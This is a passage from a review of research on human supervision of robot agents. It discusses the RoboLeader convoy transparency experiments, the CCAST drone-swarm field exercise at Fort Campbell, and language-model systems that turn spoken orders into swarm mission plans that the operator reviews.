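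Participants in this experiment had no other task, while the operator of a robot team may also have to watch video, answer messages and deal with breakdowns. The article cites Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), who gave participants other work at the same time and found that transparency changed neither decision time nor workload. That is the most relevant evidence that transparency need not slow busy operators or add to their workload. But the 2018 review also cites Helldin and colleagues (2014), whose participants classified targets more accurately when they could see how accurate and uncertain the sensors were, though they took longer and reported higher workload.

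The claim that transparency adds no workload is therefore too broad. It holds in several experiments in which people made one decision at a time, most clearly when the display did some of their calculations. None of them tested an operator with several plans waiting for approval at once, when extra reading would be most burdensome.

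## When the agent gives its reasons: the convoy experiments

In the IMPACT studies, participants chose between two plans displayed side by side. Wright and colleagues studied the effect of giving reasons in a busier setting, where participants judged RoboLeader's suggestions while supervising a convoy, watching for threats and answering questions from command. They predicted that a short reason would make people less complacent, but that more detail would undo some of the benefit.

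They ran two experiments, each with 60 participants in three groups of 20. Wright (2016) had already described both in a doctoral dissertation, *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

### Three versions of one message

Each participant led a three-vehicle convoy, like the one in the earlier RoboLeader experiment, through three half-hour missions. Icons on a map marked possible hazards on the planned route, such as a roadside bomb, a sniper or dense fog. Six times per mission, RoboLeader suggested a detour, which the participant had to accept or reject. Two of the six suggestions were wrong because the planned route was safe.

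Messages from command revealed these errors by confirming or ruling out the hazards on the map. A new message appeared about every 30 seconds, and some were for other units. All participants received the information they needed to choose the right route without RoboLeader's help.

In the first experiment, the groups differed only in what RoboLeader told them:

- **Suggestion only:** RoboLeader recommended a detour.
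- **Reason:** RoboLeader also named the hazard, for example a potential bomb.
- **Reason and age:** RoboLeader also showed how many hours ago it had received the information.

The reason gave only information that participants could find on the map, but it showed them what to check. Suppose command has reported that the fog on the planned route has lifted, and RoboLeader then recommends a detour because of fog. A participant who sees the reason can tell at once that the suggestion is out of date. Without the reason, the participant has to work out which hazard RoboLeader is responding to and then remember what command said about it.

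### What supervision added

| Average result, first experiment | Suggestion only | Reason | Reason and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | 3.25 (54%) | 1.14 (19%) | 2.65 (44%) |
| Right suggestions rejected (of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Correct decisions (of 18) | 14.10 | 15.70 | 14.70 |
| Trust rating (12 to 84) | 58.55 | 54.40 | 61.60 |
| Usability rating (8 to 56) | 46.75 | 40.75 | 45.75 |

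Participants who saw only the reason accepted significantly fewer wrong suggestions than those who saw no reason (p = 0.001) and those who also saw the information's age (p = 0.016). All three groups accepted more than 90 percent of the right suggestions. Some of these figures differ slightly between Wright and colleagues' tables. For example, a later table gives 0.75, 0.93 and 0.34 for right suggestions rejected, but the order of the groups is the same.

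An operator who accepted everything without looking would have made 12 correct decisions out of 18, because 12 of the suggestions were right. This gives a baseline for what supervision was worth:

correct decisions = 12 + wrong suggestions rejected − right suggestions rejected

Participants who did not see the agent's reasons scored 14.10, so an hour and a half of supervision added about two correct decisions. It added 3.7 for those who saw the reasons and 2.7 for those who also saw the information's age.

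The difference in total score between the groups with and without reasons narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). The groups differed clearly on wrong suggestions but hardly at all on right ones, and because two thirds of the total score came from right suggestions, the effect was harder to detect in the total. The evidence is therefore strong that reasons helped people catch errors, but weaker that they improved decisions overall.

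Participants also differed more than the averages show. Seventeen accepted none of the six wrong suggestions, and only two of them were in the group without reasons. Eight accepted all six, and six of them were in that group. The group accepted 93 percent of the right suggestions and 54 percent of the wrong ones. Its members were not guessing, because someone guessing would accept both equally often, although Wright and colleagues described the group's performance on wrong suggestions as no better than chance.

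The total score also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, although a convoy commander would not. The researchers had told participants that RoboLeader's detour was at least as safe as the planned route, so accepting a wrong suggestion meant an unnecessary detour, while rejecting a right one could mean driving past a bomb. Compared with accepting every suggestion, participants who were given reasons avoided 4.86 unnecessary detours on average but ignored 1.10 necessary ones. If ignoring a real hazard is more than about 4.4 times as bad as an unnecessary detour, accepting every suggestion would have been better.

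This makes it harder to attribute the wrong acceptances to complacency. A participant who was unsure whether a hazard had gone had good reason to take the detour, and Wright and colleagues acknowledged that participants in this experiment had no strong reason to reject the suggested route. The comparison between groups is still valid because all of them faced the same choice, but some participants may have accepted the route out of caution.

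### The best supervisors trusted the agent least

The group that supervised best gave RoboLeader the lowest trust rating, although Wright and colleagues had expected reasons to raise trust. Its trust rating was significantly lower than that of the group that also saw the information's age (p = 0.029), but not significantly lower than that of the group without reasons. It also rated RoboLeader's usability significantly lower than either of the other groups did.

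These participants probably gave lower ratings because they noticed more of RoboLeader's mistakes. They rejected almost five of the six wrong suggestions on average, while participants who weren't given reasons rejected fewer than three. Someone who accepts a wrong suggestion without realising it has no cause to lower their rating. If this explanation is right, a high rating can mean either that the agent made few mistakes or that the operator missed them.

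Counting the right and wrong suggestions that people accept is a better test of a design than trust or usability ratings. The version that showed the information's age had the highest trust rating, but its users accepted more than twice as many wrong suggestions as those who saw only the reason. The version that gave no reasons had the highest usability rating.

A measure of trust is useful only when it can be compared with how much trust the agent deserves. RoboLeader was right about two thirds of the time. The trust score was the sum of answers to 12 questionnaire items, such as whether the system was dependable, and no point on that scale corresponds to being right two thirds of the time. The ratings alone therefore can't show which group trusted RoboLeader too much.

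Low trust doesn't indicate good supervision either. In the second experiment, trust ratings were between 51 and 52 in every group, lower than in any group in the first, yet participants made fewer correct decisions than in the first. Clare had also tried and failed to improve operators' performance by lowering their trust in a planner.

### More information, but not better decisions

In the second experiment, 60 new participants did the same task with more information. The map now showed hazards on the suggested detour as well as on the planned route. RoboLeader also gave longer reasons, which covered every hazard and the weight (high, medium or low) it had given each one. The third group also saw the age of each piece of information.

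| Average result, second experiment | Suggestion only | Reasons | Reasons and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Right suggestions rejected (of 12) | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |
| Correct decisions (of 18) | 13.20 | 13.30 | 13.40 |

This time the three groups did not differ significantly on any of these results. Participants made only 1.2 to 1.4 more correct decisions than they would have by accepting every suggestion. They caught most of the wrong suggestions but also rejected between a quarter and a third of the right ones.

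Giving reasons could not reduce wrong acceptances by much, because participants without reasons already accepted only about one of the six bad recommendations. Wrong rejections could have fallen substantially, but they did not. An operator who sees why the agent recommends a detour, and how much weight it gave each hazard, should find a good suggestion easier to accept. Participants apparently could not use this information, or gave it little weight against the hazards they saw on the map.

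The signal detection scores used in the Australian experiment help separate better judgement from greater wariness. Wright and colleagues did not calculate them for the route decisions, but their group averages allow rough estimates. A higher d′ again means better judgement, and a negative c means a tendency to accept suggestions.

| | d′, first experiment | d′, second experiment | c, first experiment | c, second experiment |
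|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 1.4 | 1.5 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| Reason | 2.2 | 1.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reason and age | 1.7 | 1.3 | −0.7 | 0.0 |

In the first experiment, the agent's reason made participants more accurate and less inclined to agree with the agent. Participants without reasons had more information about the surroundings in the second experiment. Their accuracy barely changed (1.4 against 1.5), but their strong lean towards accepting became a slight lean towards rejecting. The extra information seems to have made them more cautious.

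Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions in the second experiment than in the first, but they also rejected many more right ones. Among those who saw reasons without ages, the number of correct decisions was significantly lower than in the first experiment (p = 0.003). These results call into question one of Wright and colleagues' main conclusions, that giving the operator more information can offset the harm done by a badly judged explanation.

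Wright and colleagues gave a good explanation for the change. Participants had to decide whether to reject the detour, and they saw two pieces of information about it but only one about the planned route. Two hazards on the detour gave them more grounds for rejecting it than one. The researchers therefore warned against treating the comparison as a test of only how much information an operator needs. RoboLeader's messages had also changed between the experiments, so its reasons may have made little difference in the second because they were longer, because participants knew more, or because the map had made them wary.

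People may also find it harder to combine several sources of information than to check one fact. Participants in the second experiment took 10.9 to 12.5 seconds per decision on average, compared with 7.5 to 8.1 seconds in the first. They were slower when they were wrong than when they were right, which suggests that many errors came from difficult decisions and few from carelessness.

### Why did the extra detail do harm?

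In the first experiment, giving a reason lost most of its benefit when the agent also reported how old the information was. Wright and colleagues considered three explanations: participants became complacent, they had too much to process, or they did not know how to interpret the information's age. The measurements fit the third explanation best but don't settle the question.

Complacency is hard to test here because the researchers defined complacent behaviour as accepting a wrong suggestion. That definition doesn't distinguish someone who studies a suggestion carefully and misjudges it from someone who accepts it without thinking. The researchers therefore also looked at decision times, assuming that a quick wrong acceptance shows a lack of thought.

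Decision times in the first experiment do not support the claim that the group that saw ages was complacent. Its members took 7.9 seconds on average to accept a wrong suggestion, about the same as the group without reasons (8.0 seconds). The group that supervised best accepted wrong suggestions fastest, at 6.1 seconds. The researchers treat faster wrong acceptances as a sign of greater complacency, so by their rule this group was the most complacent when it erred. That is hard to believe, since it also erred least. But only 11 people in the group accepted any wrong suggestion, so its average may not mean much.

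The case for complacency in the second experiment depends on an average time for which Wright and colleagues report two different values. One table gives the group that saw ages an average of 12.39 seconds for wrong acceptances, about the same as for its correct rejections. The researchers took this as a possible sign that some participants had stopped deliberating. A later table gives 15.70 seconds for wrong acceptances, with very wide variation, and 12.94 seconds for correct rejections. By those figures, participants took longer when they were wrong, which suggests that they found the decisions difficult.

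The researchers also gave participants a questionnaire meant to identify people prone to complacency. Scores predicted nothing in the first experiment. In the second, high scorers in the two groups given reasons caught fewer wrong suggestions, as expected. But across all groups, high scorers also rejected more correct suggestions and trusted RoboLeader less, the opposite of what over-reliance would produce. High scorers may have found the whole task harder.

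Overload probably does not explain the results of the first experiment, because the age added only one number to a short message. Workload ratings were 64.70 without reasons, 65.19 with the reason and 60.70 with the reason and age, and the differences were not significant. The group that saw ages also reported the least time pressure and frustration. Eye tracking found no significant differences between the groups in how often or how long participants fixed their eyes on something, or in how wide their pupils were.

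The second experiment offers a little more support for overload. Participants who saw several hazards with their weights and ages spotted fewer threats around the convoy than those who saw the same information without ages, 40.30 against 47.65 (p = 0.052). People with smaller working memories also accepted more wrong suggestions. But this applied across all three groups, and workload was again lowest, though not significantly, among those who saw ages. Participants' pupils were smaller when the agent gave reasons, which suggests that reasons made the task less demanding.

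These measures could have missed brief overload, because participants rated their workload only once, after all three missions, and the researchers averaged the eye measurements over whole missions. The eye-tracking results also don't show whether participants read the relevant message from command before accepting a suggestion. Not reading it would have been the most direct evidence of complacency, since a participant who never looked at the message could not have checked the suggestion.

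Participants may still have been unsure what the age of RoboLeader's information meant. The researchers told them that it showed when RoboLeader had received the information, but not how to use it. If RoboLeader's report of a bomb is an hour old and command has just ruled out the bomb, the participant should rely on command's newer message. But a participant might think that an hour is recent and that RoboLeader must have information that command lacks. Another might discount a six-hour-old report even though command has just confirmed it.

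The results are consistent with people using the age in different ways, which would have helped some and hurt others. Twelve participants in the first experiment made all 18 decisions correctly, and half of them were in the group that saw ages. That group also included most of the participants who were given reasons and accepted more than half of the wrong suggestions. A uniform effect such as overload would be less likely to produce so many perfect scores.

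An explanation can also increase over-reliance by making the agent look better informed than it is. The group that saw the age of the information gave RoboLeader the highest trust rating, although RoboLeader made the same mistakes for every group. Participants may have taken a precise number as a sign that RoboLeader had checked how current its information was. Wright and colleagues did not test this, and confusion about what the number meant could also have contributed to the over-reliance.

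An experiment could separate these explanations by adding two groups. One would receive a rule for using the age, such as always following the newer report. The other would see an equally short but irrelevant detail. If the rule removed the harm, the ambiguity caused it. If the irrelevant detail also raised trust and wrong acceptances, people were responding to the appearance of precision. Until this is tested, the practical lesson is to leave out details that operators have not learned to use.

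### Reasons without better understanding

RoboLeader told participants why it recommended a detour. To test whether this helped them understand the convoy's situation, the researchers asked them during the missions why the convoy was on its current route. Answers did not differ significantly between the groups in either experiment. People can apparently use a reason to check one suggestion without understanding the overall situation any better.

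The group that saw ages in the first experiment knew more about its surroundings. It scored significantly higher than the group that saw only the reason on questions such as how many dump trucks the convoy had passed. Wright and colleagues suspected that these participants had paid attention to the surroundings at the expense of the route decisions. That would support the complacency explanation, because participants would have had less attention for the messages from command. But if the group had spent much more time watching, it should have spotted more threats than the others, and it did not.

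In the first experiment, giving reasons had one benefit outside the route decisions. Participants who saw the reasons reported an average of 16.35 false threats, compared with 20.80 for those who did not (p = 0.033), and the groups spotted about the same number of real threats. But in the second experiment, participants without reasons reported about as many false threats as the others.

### How far the results reach

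The researchers recruited participants, whose average age was about 21, through a University of Central Florida system used by students and local residents. Each participant did one session, with an hour and a half of training and about two hours of missions. That is too short to show whether operators keep reading an agent's reasons after weeks of routine suggestions. The researchers also excluded five people who fell asleep during their sessions, so the results leave out some of the least attentive supervisors, who matter most in a study of complacency.

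With 20 people per group, the experiments could have missed small differences in workload or understanding. The researchers also made many comparisons, so isolated results near the significance threshold are weak evidence.

RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time, so participants received a wrong suggestion about every 15 minutes and had good cause to read the reasons. Operators with a more reliable agent might stop reading them. Gegoff and colleagues found that transparency improved correct rejections only with a less reliable agent, which suggests that reasons may be less useful with more reliable agents than they were in the first experiment.

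The simulation also paused when the participant acknowledged a suggestion and resumed after they had decided, so they could read a long explanation without missing a threat or getting closer to a bomb. In the second experiment, participants who were given reasons took about 12.5 seconds per decision. A real convoy travelling at 30 kilometres per hour would cover about 100 metres in that time. The experiments therefore can't show whether reasons would still be worth reading if reading them took time away from the operator's other work.

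## A field exercise with one commander and a swarm of robots

The convoy simulation paused while participants decided what to do, but real robots keep moving. In November 2021, two people took turns directing a swarm of drones and ground robots through a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) concluded from this exercise that one person can supervise such a swarm.

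The exercise was the last in OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Two teams built swarms for it, one of which was CCAST (Command and Control of Aggregate Swarm Tactics). Adams and colleagues work at two of the organisations in the CCAST team, so they were evaluating their own team's system.

### From a tactic to a flight path

The operator, whom the team called the swarm commander, wore a virtual reality headset that showed the town as a three-dimensional model. To inspect a building, the commander pointed at it and chose a tactic called Surveil. A program called the dispatcher then picked the nearest free vehicles with suitable equipment. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) describes the usual group as four drones with forward-facing cameras for the walls and a fifth with a downward-facing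 camera for the roof. Each drone planned its own route and reported its position and anything it found over a radio network. The dispatcher passed these reports to the commander's display.

The team also prepared mission plans in advance that grouped many tactics into phases. The commander could launch dozens of vehicles by starting a phase, but couldn't restructure the plan during the mission. To respond to new information, the commander had to issue separate tactics.

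The dispatcher chose vehicles without requiring the commander's approval. The commander could see which ones it had sent by pointing at the tactic on the display. That puts the choice of vehicles at about level 7 or 8 on the scale of automation, well above RoboLeader's level 5. The commander could still name particular vehicles, which OPS-USERS did not allow, but doing so took longer.

The commander worked in a room with no view of the swarm and could hear the drones take off but could not hear the ground robots. The team left out live video because in earlier exercises the pictures had been too poor and the connections too unreliable. Each robot appeared as an icon that could show its battery level, connection and current task. The displayed position could be wrong by up to 5 metres. Robots lost contact when buildings or trees blocked their path to the radio mast.

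The robots' search was easier than a real one because bombs, enemies and intelligence were represented by printed codes that the cameras could read reliably. Adams and colleagues acknowledged that software recognising real objects might make more mistakes and so increase the commander's workload.

### How many robots the commander had

CCAST brought 44 ground robots and 139 drones to Fort Campbell. The vehicles cost between about $750 and $3,900 each. The mock town had 43 buildings in an area of roughly 350 by 285 metres. The team completed 20 shifts of between 1 and 3.5 hours, and Adams and colleagues have workload data from 12. Four of those 12 took place in a hotel conference room with only virtual vehicles, because it was raining.

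The 100 robots in the title include virtual ones. On the main days of data collection, one commander had between 81 and 93 real vehicles available, and virtual vehicles brought the total above 100. On 16 November, the commander sent out 74 different real vehicles, many of them more than once. Unlike the real vehicles, the virtual ones always carried out their orders and never got in each other's way.

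Even 74 is far above the fan-out of 4 to 9 or more found in simulated searches. But participants in those searches had to watch each robot's video, while the CCAST commander gave orders to groups and let software read the codes. Adams also told IEEE Spectrum that the earlier research had focused on ground robots, which must get past kerbs and other barriers that drones can often fly over.

### Estimating workload from the body

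Each commander wore a chest strap that measured heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded speech. A meter on the table measured noise. Every five seconds, neural networks used the previous 30 seconds of data to estimate the mental, physical, hearing and speaking demands of the work. An algorithm combined these estimates with a value for visual demands into a score from 0 to 100, and a score of 60 or more counted as overload.

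The visual part was not a measurement, because an eye tracker would not fit with the headset. Adams and colleagues filled the gap with an average from an older model of a person supervising one large drone:

workload = 100 × (measured parts + averages for missing parts) ÷ 70.4

The highest total in the older model here is 70.4. The visual average was fixed, so the score could not rise just because the commander had more to look at. This is a serious gap, since Adams and colleagues describe the task as heavily dependent on vision. The noise meter also malfunctioned on every shift, so they replaced its bad readings with random values close to the average.

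Stress may have pushed the score in the other direction. Some estimates of physical workload were very high when the commander was under stress but not moving much, probably because stress raises heart rate and breathing rate.

With these caveats, 377 of the 12,181 usable estimates, or 3.1 percent, reached overload. That is about half an hour out of 17 hours. The table gives the results of the eight shifts at the mock town, with the commanders labelled A and B:

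| Shift | Commander | Real vehicles available | Average workload | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | B | About 55 | 48.7 | 3.3% |
| 13 November | A | 74 | 44.4 | 2.2% |
| 14 November | A | About 90 | 43.1 | 0.5% |
| 16 November | B | 91 | 50.5 | 7.7% |
| 17 November, midday | B | 118 planned, later 81 | 50.3 | 6.1% |
| 17 November, afternoon | A | 31 | 41.7 | 0% |
| 18 November, morning | B | 27 | 48.4 | 2.3% |
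| 18 November, afternoon | A, sharing command with B | 140 | 42.2 | 0% |

Commander B's average was only about 2 points higher with 91 real vehicles than with 27. This would fit with the work depending more on the number of orders and problems than on the number of robots. But the fixed visual average could have hidden some of the increase, and the weather, missions and virtual vehicles also differed between shifts.

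The 3.1 percent also includes long periods when few or no real vehicles were moving. The team spent much of the midday shift on 17 November restarting the network, and the commander's estimates during that time still counted towards the total.

The commanders rated their own workload about every ten minutes, and their ratings were generally lower than the estimates. On 17 November, the commander was too distracted to give the rating due at 12:40, when the estimated workload was in the overload range.

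### What was happening during overload

The most overload occurred on 16 November, when visitors came to watch and the team launched as many vehicles as it could at once. In the first 35 minutes, 16 percent of the estimates were in overload, compared with about 5 percent after the visitors left. The estimate peaked while the commander was trying to find out which vehicles were stuck above the launch area, and whether those coming back had finished their tasks or had run into a simulated weapon. The longest period of overload that day lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds, while the commander worked out how many vehicles were still active and how many drones needed new batteries.

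These are basic questions of situation awareness. The software had taken over choosing vehicles and planning their routes, but the commander still had to work out what had happened to the vehicles.

During the midday shift on 17 November, wind gusts reached 28 miles per hour and the radio network needed several restarts. Each one also meant restarting every vehicle and the dispatcher. The longest overload of the exercise, 4 minutes and 15 seconds, occurred while the commander was trying to issue tactics during these failures.

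At 13:31, the commander launched the mission plan but received no position reports. Almost immediately, drones of the oldest type began to fall, probably because of the wind, and colleagues asked for the drones to be brought back. The software had let one person launch dozens of drones with one command, but that person could not recall them while the connection was down. At 13:37, once the position reports came back, the commander began ordering the rest of the oldest type to return.

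Commander A said the team was "flying blind" on another occasion, when it kept giving orders even though the display was at least half a minute out of date.

The commanders' accounts suggest how much the dispatcher helped when it worked. During one early shift, the dispatcher was assigning real and virtual drones to the same tactics, so Commander A had to select virtual ones by hand, knowing that launching a real drone by mistake could endanger the safety crew. Commander A recalled feeling "red lined" when unable to trust the automatic choice. One of the commanders said that picking vehicles individually left no attention for higher-level tasks.

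Those memories are the closest the exercise came to a comparison with and without the mediating agent. Adams and colleagues did not repeat a mission with automatic selection switched off, so nobody knows how much it reduced workload. They also report no mission scores or tests of the commanders' awareness, although they write that the commanders completed the missions.

Both commanders had helped develop the system, had worked on the project since 2017 and used the interface for several hours a week. On 17 November, commander B repaired a fault in the display during the mission and later restored the position reports by changing a communication setting. A soldier trained only to use the system probably could not have done either. The results therefore show that two expert developers could run the swarm, but not that ordinary operators could.

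### Traffic jams over the launch area

Congestion also made work for the commander. The vehicles had to start from a small area and return to it, although they could not locate themselves precisely. Brown and Adams counted a vehicle as blocked when it could not find a clear path. A blocked vehicle kept looking for one, and a drone used up its battery hovering while it looked. The commander could help by nudging the drone to a different height, or by stopping it and giving it a new order.

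On 16 November, 241 blockages lasted a minute or less, 195 of them under 30 seconds, and very few lasted longer. Commanders normally gave vehicles time to free themselves. While visitors were watching, commander B began issuing orders to clear the blockages sooner, and the workload estimates rose.

Much of that effort may have been unnecessary. Brown and Adams ran the same mission plan 20 times in simulation without a commander intervening, and an average of 203 blockages cleared within about 30 seconds. The comparison is not exact, because the simulation had no enemies to disable the drones. Still, the result suggests that most blockages would have cleared without help, much as the robot in Jiang and colleagues' tunnels often freed itself if people waited.

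Better planning could also reduce the commander's work. In simulations before the exercise, 60 drones usually spent less total time blocked when launched in two or three waves than when launched all together. Six waves sometimes made congestion worse again.

### The people behind one commander

Adams and colleagues don't say how many support staff there were, but they describe many jobs. Safety spotters watched the vehicles in the field, and one team member ran the dispatcher from another area. Others set out the vehicles and changed drone batteries, which lasted 10 to 20 minutes. Keeping 81 drones in the air for two hours would take roughly 400 to 900 battery changes. When simulated weapons had disabled many drones, a person had to walk through the launch area with a device that reactivated them.

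Another team member chose which mission plan and tactics to use, and the commander sometimes carried out those instructions. Both commanders said that talking to colleagues added to their workload. One singled out a colleague who kept switching between asking for information and asking for new orders.

OFFSET's other team, led by the defence company Northrop Grumman, was more explicit about its division of labour. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, report that one user controlled 174 real vehicles at Fort Campbell. But they divided the human team into five roles:

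- The swarm commander set the objectives and planned the mission.
- The swarm operator turned the plan into tactics for the swarm.
- The swarm health engineer monitored the network and dealt with faults.
- The field operations officer organised launches, recovery and safety.
- Field support staff handled and maintained the vehicles.

Taranta and colleagues wrote that each role carried about as much responsibility as one person could handle. They expected the need for field support to shrink as the technology improved.

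The total number of people matters most when the aim is to save labour. If 12 people kept 91 vehicles running, there would be fewer than eight vehicles per person, even though only one person gave the swarm its orders. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams argues that large-scale drone delivery makes business sense but will need a single person to be responsible for many drones. Whether it saves money will also depend on how many other people are needed to charge, repair and recover the drones.

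Adding a second commander did not clearly help. When the two shared control on 18 November, commander A reported a lower workload but commander B reported a higher one. They had to tell each other what they were doing and work out which of them had caused events near the boundary between their areas.

### When the size of the swarm changes

Researchers rarely get to study swarms this large. Miller, Adams and colleagues (2021) explained in the conference panel *Human Factors Issues and Challenges In Research on 'Many-Agent' Control Applications* that many robots are hard to deploy in the field and to simulate accurately. People have to divide their attention between many jobs and make sense of group behaviour that no single robot displays. In *Human-Swarm Partnerships*, Steane, Oakes and colleagues reviewed 55 articles on people working with swarms and found very little guidance for designers.

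A small online experiment can control conditions that a field exercise cannot. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when robots join or leave a swarm, as they did constantly at Fort Campbell. Participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. One drone disappeared from each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7.

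In the first study, 16 people watched clips of swarms of 4 to 20 drones, and the number stayed the same or changed by two from one clip to the next. In the second, 18 people saw swarms of 8 to 24, with changes of up to 16. The researchers compared ratings for the same number of drones according to how many had appeared in the previous clip. For example, they could compare ratings of ten drones shown after twelve with ratings of ten shown after ten.

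After a small decrease in the number of drones, participants generally rated their workload the same as or higher than when the number had not changed. After a small increase, they rated it the same or lower. The pattern was similar for changes of four drones but disappeared for changes of eight or more. Hunt and colleagues concluded that some of the strain of a larger swarm persists after it shrinks, and that people can be eased into a larger one.

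The researchers had predicted that larger changes in the number of drones would shift workload further from its usual level. The ratings moved closer to that level instead, yet the researchers counted this as support for their prediction, arguing that a big change "shocks" people and resets their workload. The accuracy results fit the original prediction better, because accuracy changed little after small changes but fell after an increase of eight drones and rose after a decrease of eight.

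Participants may also have kept each rating close to their previous one. Someone who rated twelve drones at 5 might also rate ten drones at 5, even if the task had become slightly easier. That would produce the same pattern for small changes without any lasting strain. The groups were small, and Hunt and colleagues report no significance tests, so their advice to add robots gradually and remove them in larger groups needs testing before use.

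The task was also very different from a commander's job, as the researchers acknowledged, because software can usually detect a missing drone by itself. At Fort Campbell, the display kept a running count of available vehicles. The commander had difficulty finding out why vehicles had stopped or turned back, and deciding what to do with those that remained.

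## Language models that turn orders into plans for drone swarms

The commanders at Fort Campbell had to fit each mission to tactics that engineers had prepared in advance. An operator can instead give the order in ordinary words to a large language model, which is software trained on huge amounts of text to answer requests with text. The model splits the order into tasks, assigns drones to them and reports back in prose.

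Earlier agents left this translation to the operator. A language model can turn a correct order into the wrong mission. An operator who speaks freely can also ask for something the robots can't do, which a menu would not list.

### One order, from words to flight

*An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such an order. The operator wants two drones to go immediately to a collapsed building with a red roof in area B and check for signs of life, while a third drone relays radio signals from high above. Without an agent, the operator would have to find the building's coordinates, plan two routes around obstacles, set up the sensors, position the relay drone and watch all three.

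Their system, LLM-CRF, handles the order in four steps:

1. Whisper, a speech recognition model, converts the spoken order into text, and LLaVA-1.6, a model that interprets images, lists the objects in the drones' video.
2. The core language model, Qwen-14B-Chat, combines this with the earlier conversation and the drones' status. It then fills in a form with the type of task, the target, the priority, any constraints and the area.
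3. The model looks up the drones' abilities and standard search tactics, assigns the tasks, puts them in order and writes a program for the drones.
4. The operator receives a short summary of the plan and can also open the program and the model's stated reasoning. The drones don't start until the operator confirms. If the operator rejects the plan, the system treats the correction as a constraint on the next one.

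The meaning of an order can get lost when a language model turns it into a plan. The failures in this table are invented, but they fit Ji and colleagues' experiment, in which only one of the three drones had an infrared camera.

| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous words | Two collapsed buildings in area B have reddish roofs, and the model picks the nearer one. |
| Unstated limits | The operator assumes that the drones will keep clear of a rescue helicopter in the next street, but doesn't mention it. |
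| Infeasible plan | The order needs two drones that can detect body heat. The team has one, so the model adds the mapping drone, which has an ordinary camera. |
| Incomplete summary | The model reports that two drones are searching the building, and leaves out that only one can detect body heat. |

A written summary is a weak check on the first error. A summary such as "two drones to the collapsed red-roofed building in area B" repeats the operator's own words, so it looks right even if the program sends the drones to a different building. The coordinates in the code would reveal the mistake, but few operators will read code during a rescue. Marking the target on a map would make the mistake much easier to catch. The unstated limit is harder to catch because the operator has to notice something missing from both the order and the plan.

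Ji and colleagues claim that sending the confirmed program straight to the drones completely removes the risk of errors by the language model during execution. This step ensures that the drones fly the program the operator approved, but it can't remove a mistake that was already in the program.

An agent might also learn what operators want by watching what they do. Maben, Jena and colleagues are building a platform for this (*Towards Intent-Aware Human-Robot Teaming*, 2026). It logs actions such as switching cameras and steering around debris, but they have so far demonstrated it only on an example mission.

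### Faster than writing code

Ji and colleagues recruited ten drone operators: three experts, four with intermediate experience and three novices. Each operator attempted ten simulated disaster scenes with each of four methods, for a total of 400 missions. One drone mapped obstacles, one searched for survivors with its infrared camera, and one maintained the radio link. A mission failed if a drone hit an obstacle, broke the radio link or entered a zone of strong wind. These zones could appear at random places after the first minute.

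| Average result | Code written by hand | Language model alone | LLM-CRF without review | LLM-CRF with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful missions | 87% | 11% | 62% | 94% |
| Survivors found | 93.1% | 68.5% | 79.8% | 94.8% |
| Mission time (seconds) | 1,295 | 393 | 387 | 463 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 71.2 | 68.5 | 42.8 | 28.3 |

The "language model alone" was the same Qwen model without the knowledge base and worked examples. Its 11 percent success rate suggests that the system depended heavily on the material the researchers supplied about drones and search tactics.

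With the full system, missions took 64.2 percent less time than with code written by hand. Success rates differed by only seven missions in 100, which could be due to chance. Workload fell by about 60 percent. The abstract gives the reduction as 42.9 percent, but that figure is the difference in points.

The manual condition is a poor stand-in for how people direct drones. Participants had to write and debug a Python program, although the abstract says LLM-CRF was compared with traditional command-based interfaces. Operators of RoboLeader, OPS-USERS and the Fort Campbell swarm never had to write code. A realistic alternative would be a map with ready-made search patterns. If an operator needed 500 seconds with such a map, LLM-CRF would save 37 seconds, or 7 percent.

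The comparison is fair for the narrower question of whether the system can write a mission program as well as a person, because every method had to produce the same kind of program from the same information. Times for hand-written code varied far more, with a standard deviation of 418 seconds against 51, probably because some participants were much better programmers than others.

The experiment hardly tested whether the system interprets orders correctly, because the goals and rules were the same in every mission and only the scene changed. The 94 percent success rate therefore can't show how often the system would choose the right building. Three drones are also too few to show whether a language model raises fan-out, since people in earlier experiments directed four or more without one.

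### What the operator's review added

When the system carried out its first plan without review, 38 percent of missions failed. Wind zones accounted for 19 of those percentage points, a badly placed relay drone for 12 and errors in finding a path around obstacles for 7. The wind appeared after the mission had begun, so even a perfect reading of the order could not have prevented that half of the failures.

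Operators helped by giving the system information it lacked. For example, after a weather alert, an operator might tell it to avoid the north-west. When operators flagged a problem, the system replanned successfully 97 percent of the time. Ji and colleagues don't report how many faulty plans operators approved, so the experiment can't show how carefully operators checked the plans.

Missions took an average of 76 seconds longer with review. The true delay may be smaller, because the researchers timed failed missions only until they failed, and more missions failed without review.

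The effect of review on workload is unclear because Ji and colleagues report it inconsistently. Their results table shows that participants reported lower workload when they reviewed plans (28.3) than when they did not (42.8), but the text swaps the two numbers and describes a small increase. If the table is right, participants may have rated missions without review as more demanding because more of those missions failed.

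### Checking a plan against formal rules

A language model can produce a plan that reads well but puts the steps in the wrong order. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*, try to prevent this with temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events. (This team, led from Peking University, is separate from the RoboLeader researchers.) Many of their rules have this form:

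□(event → ◇response)

The square means "always" and the diamond means "eventually", so whenever the event occurs, the response must follow sooner or later. A rule can also contain a sequence:

□(trapped person → ◇(inspect ∧ ◇rescue))

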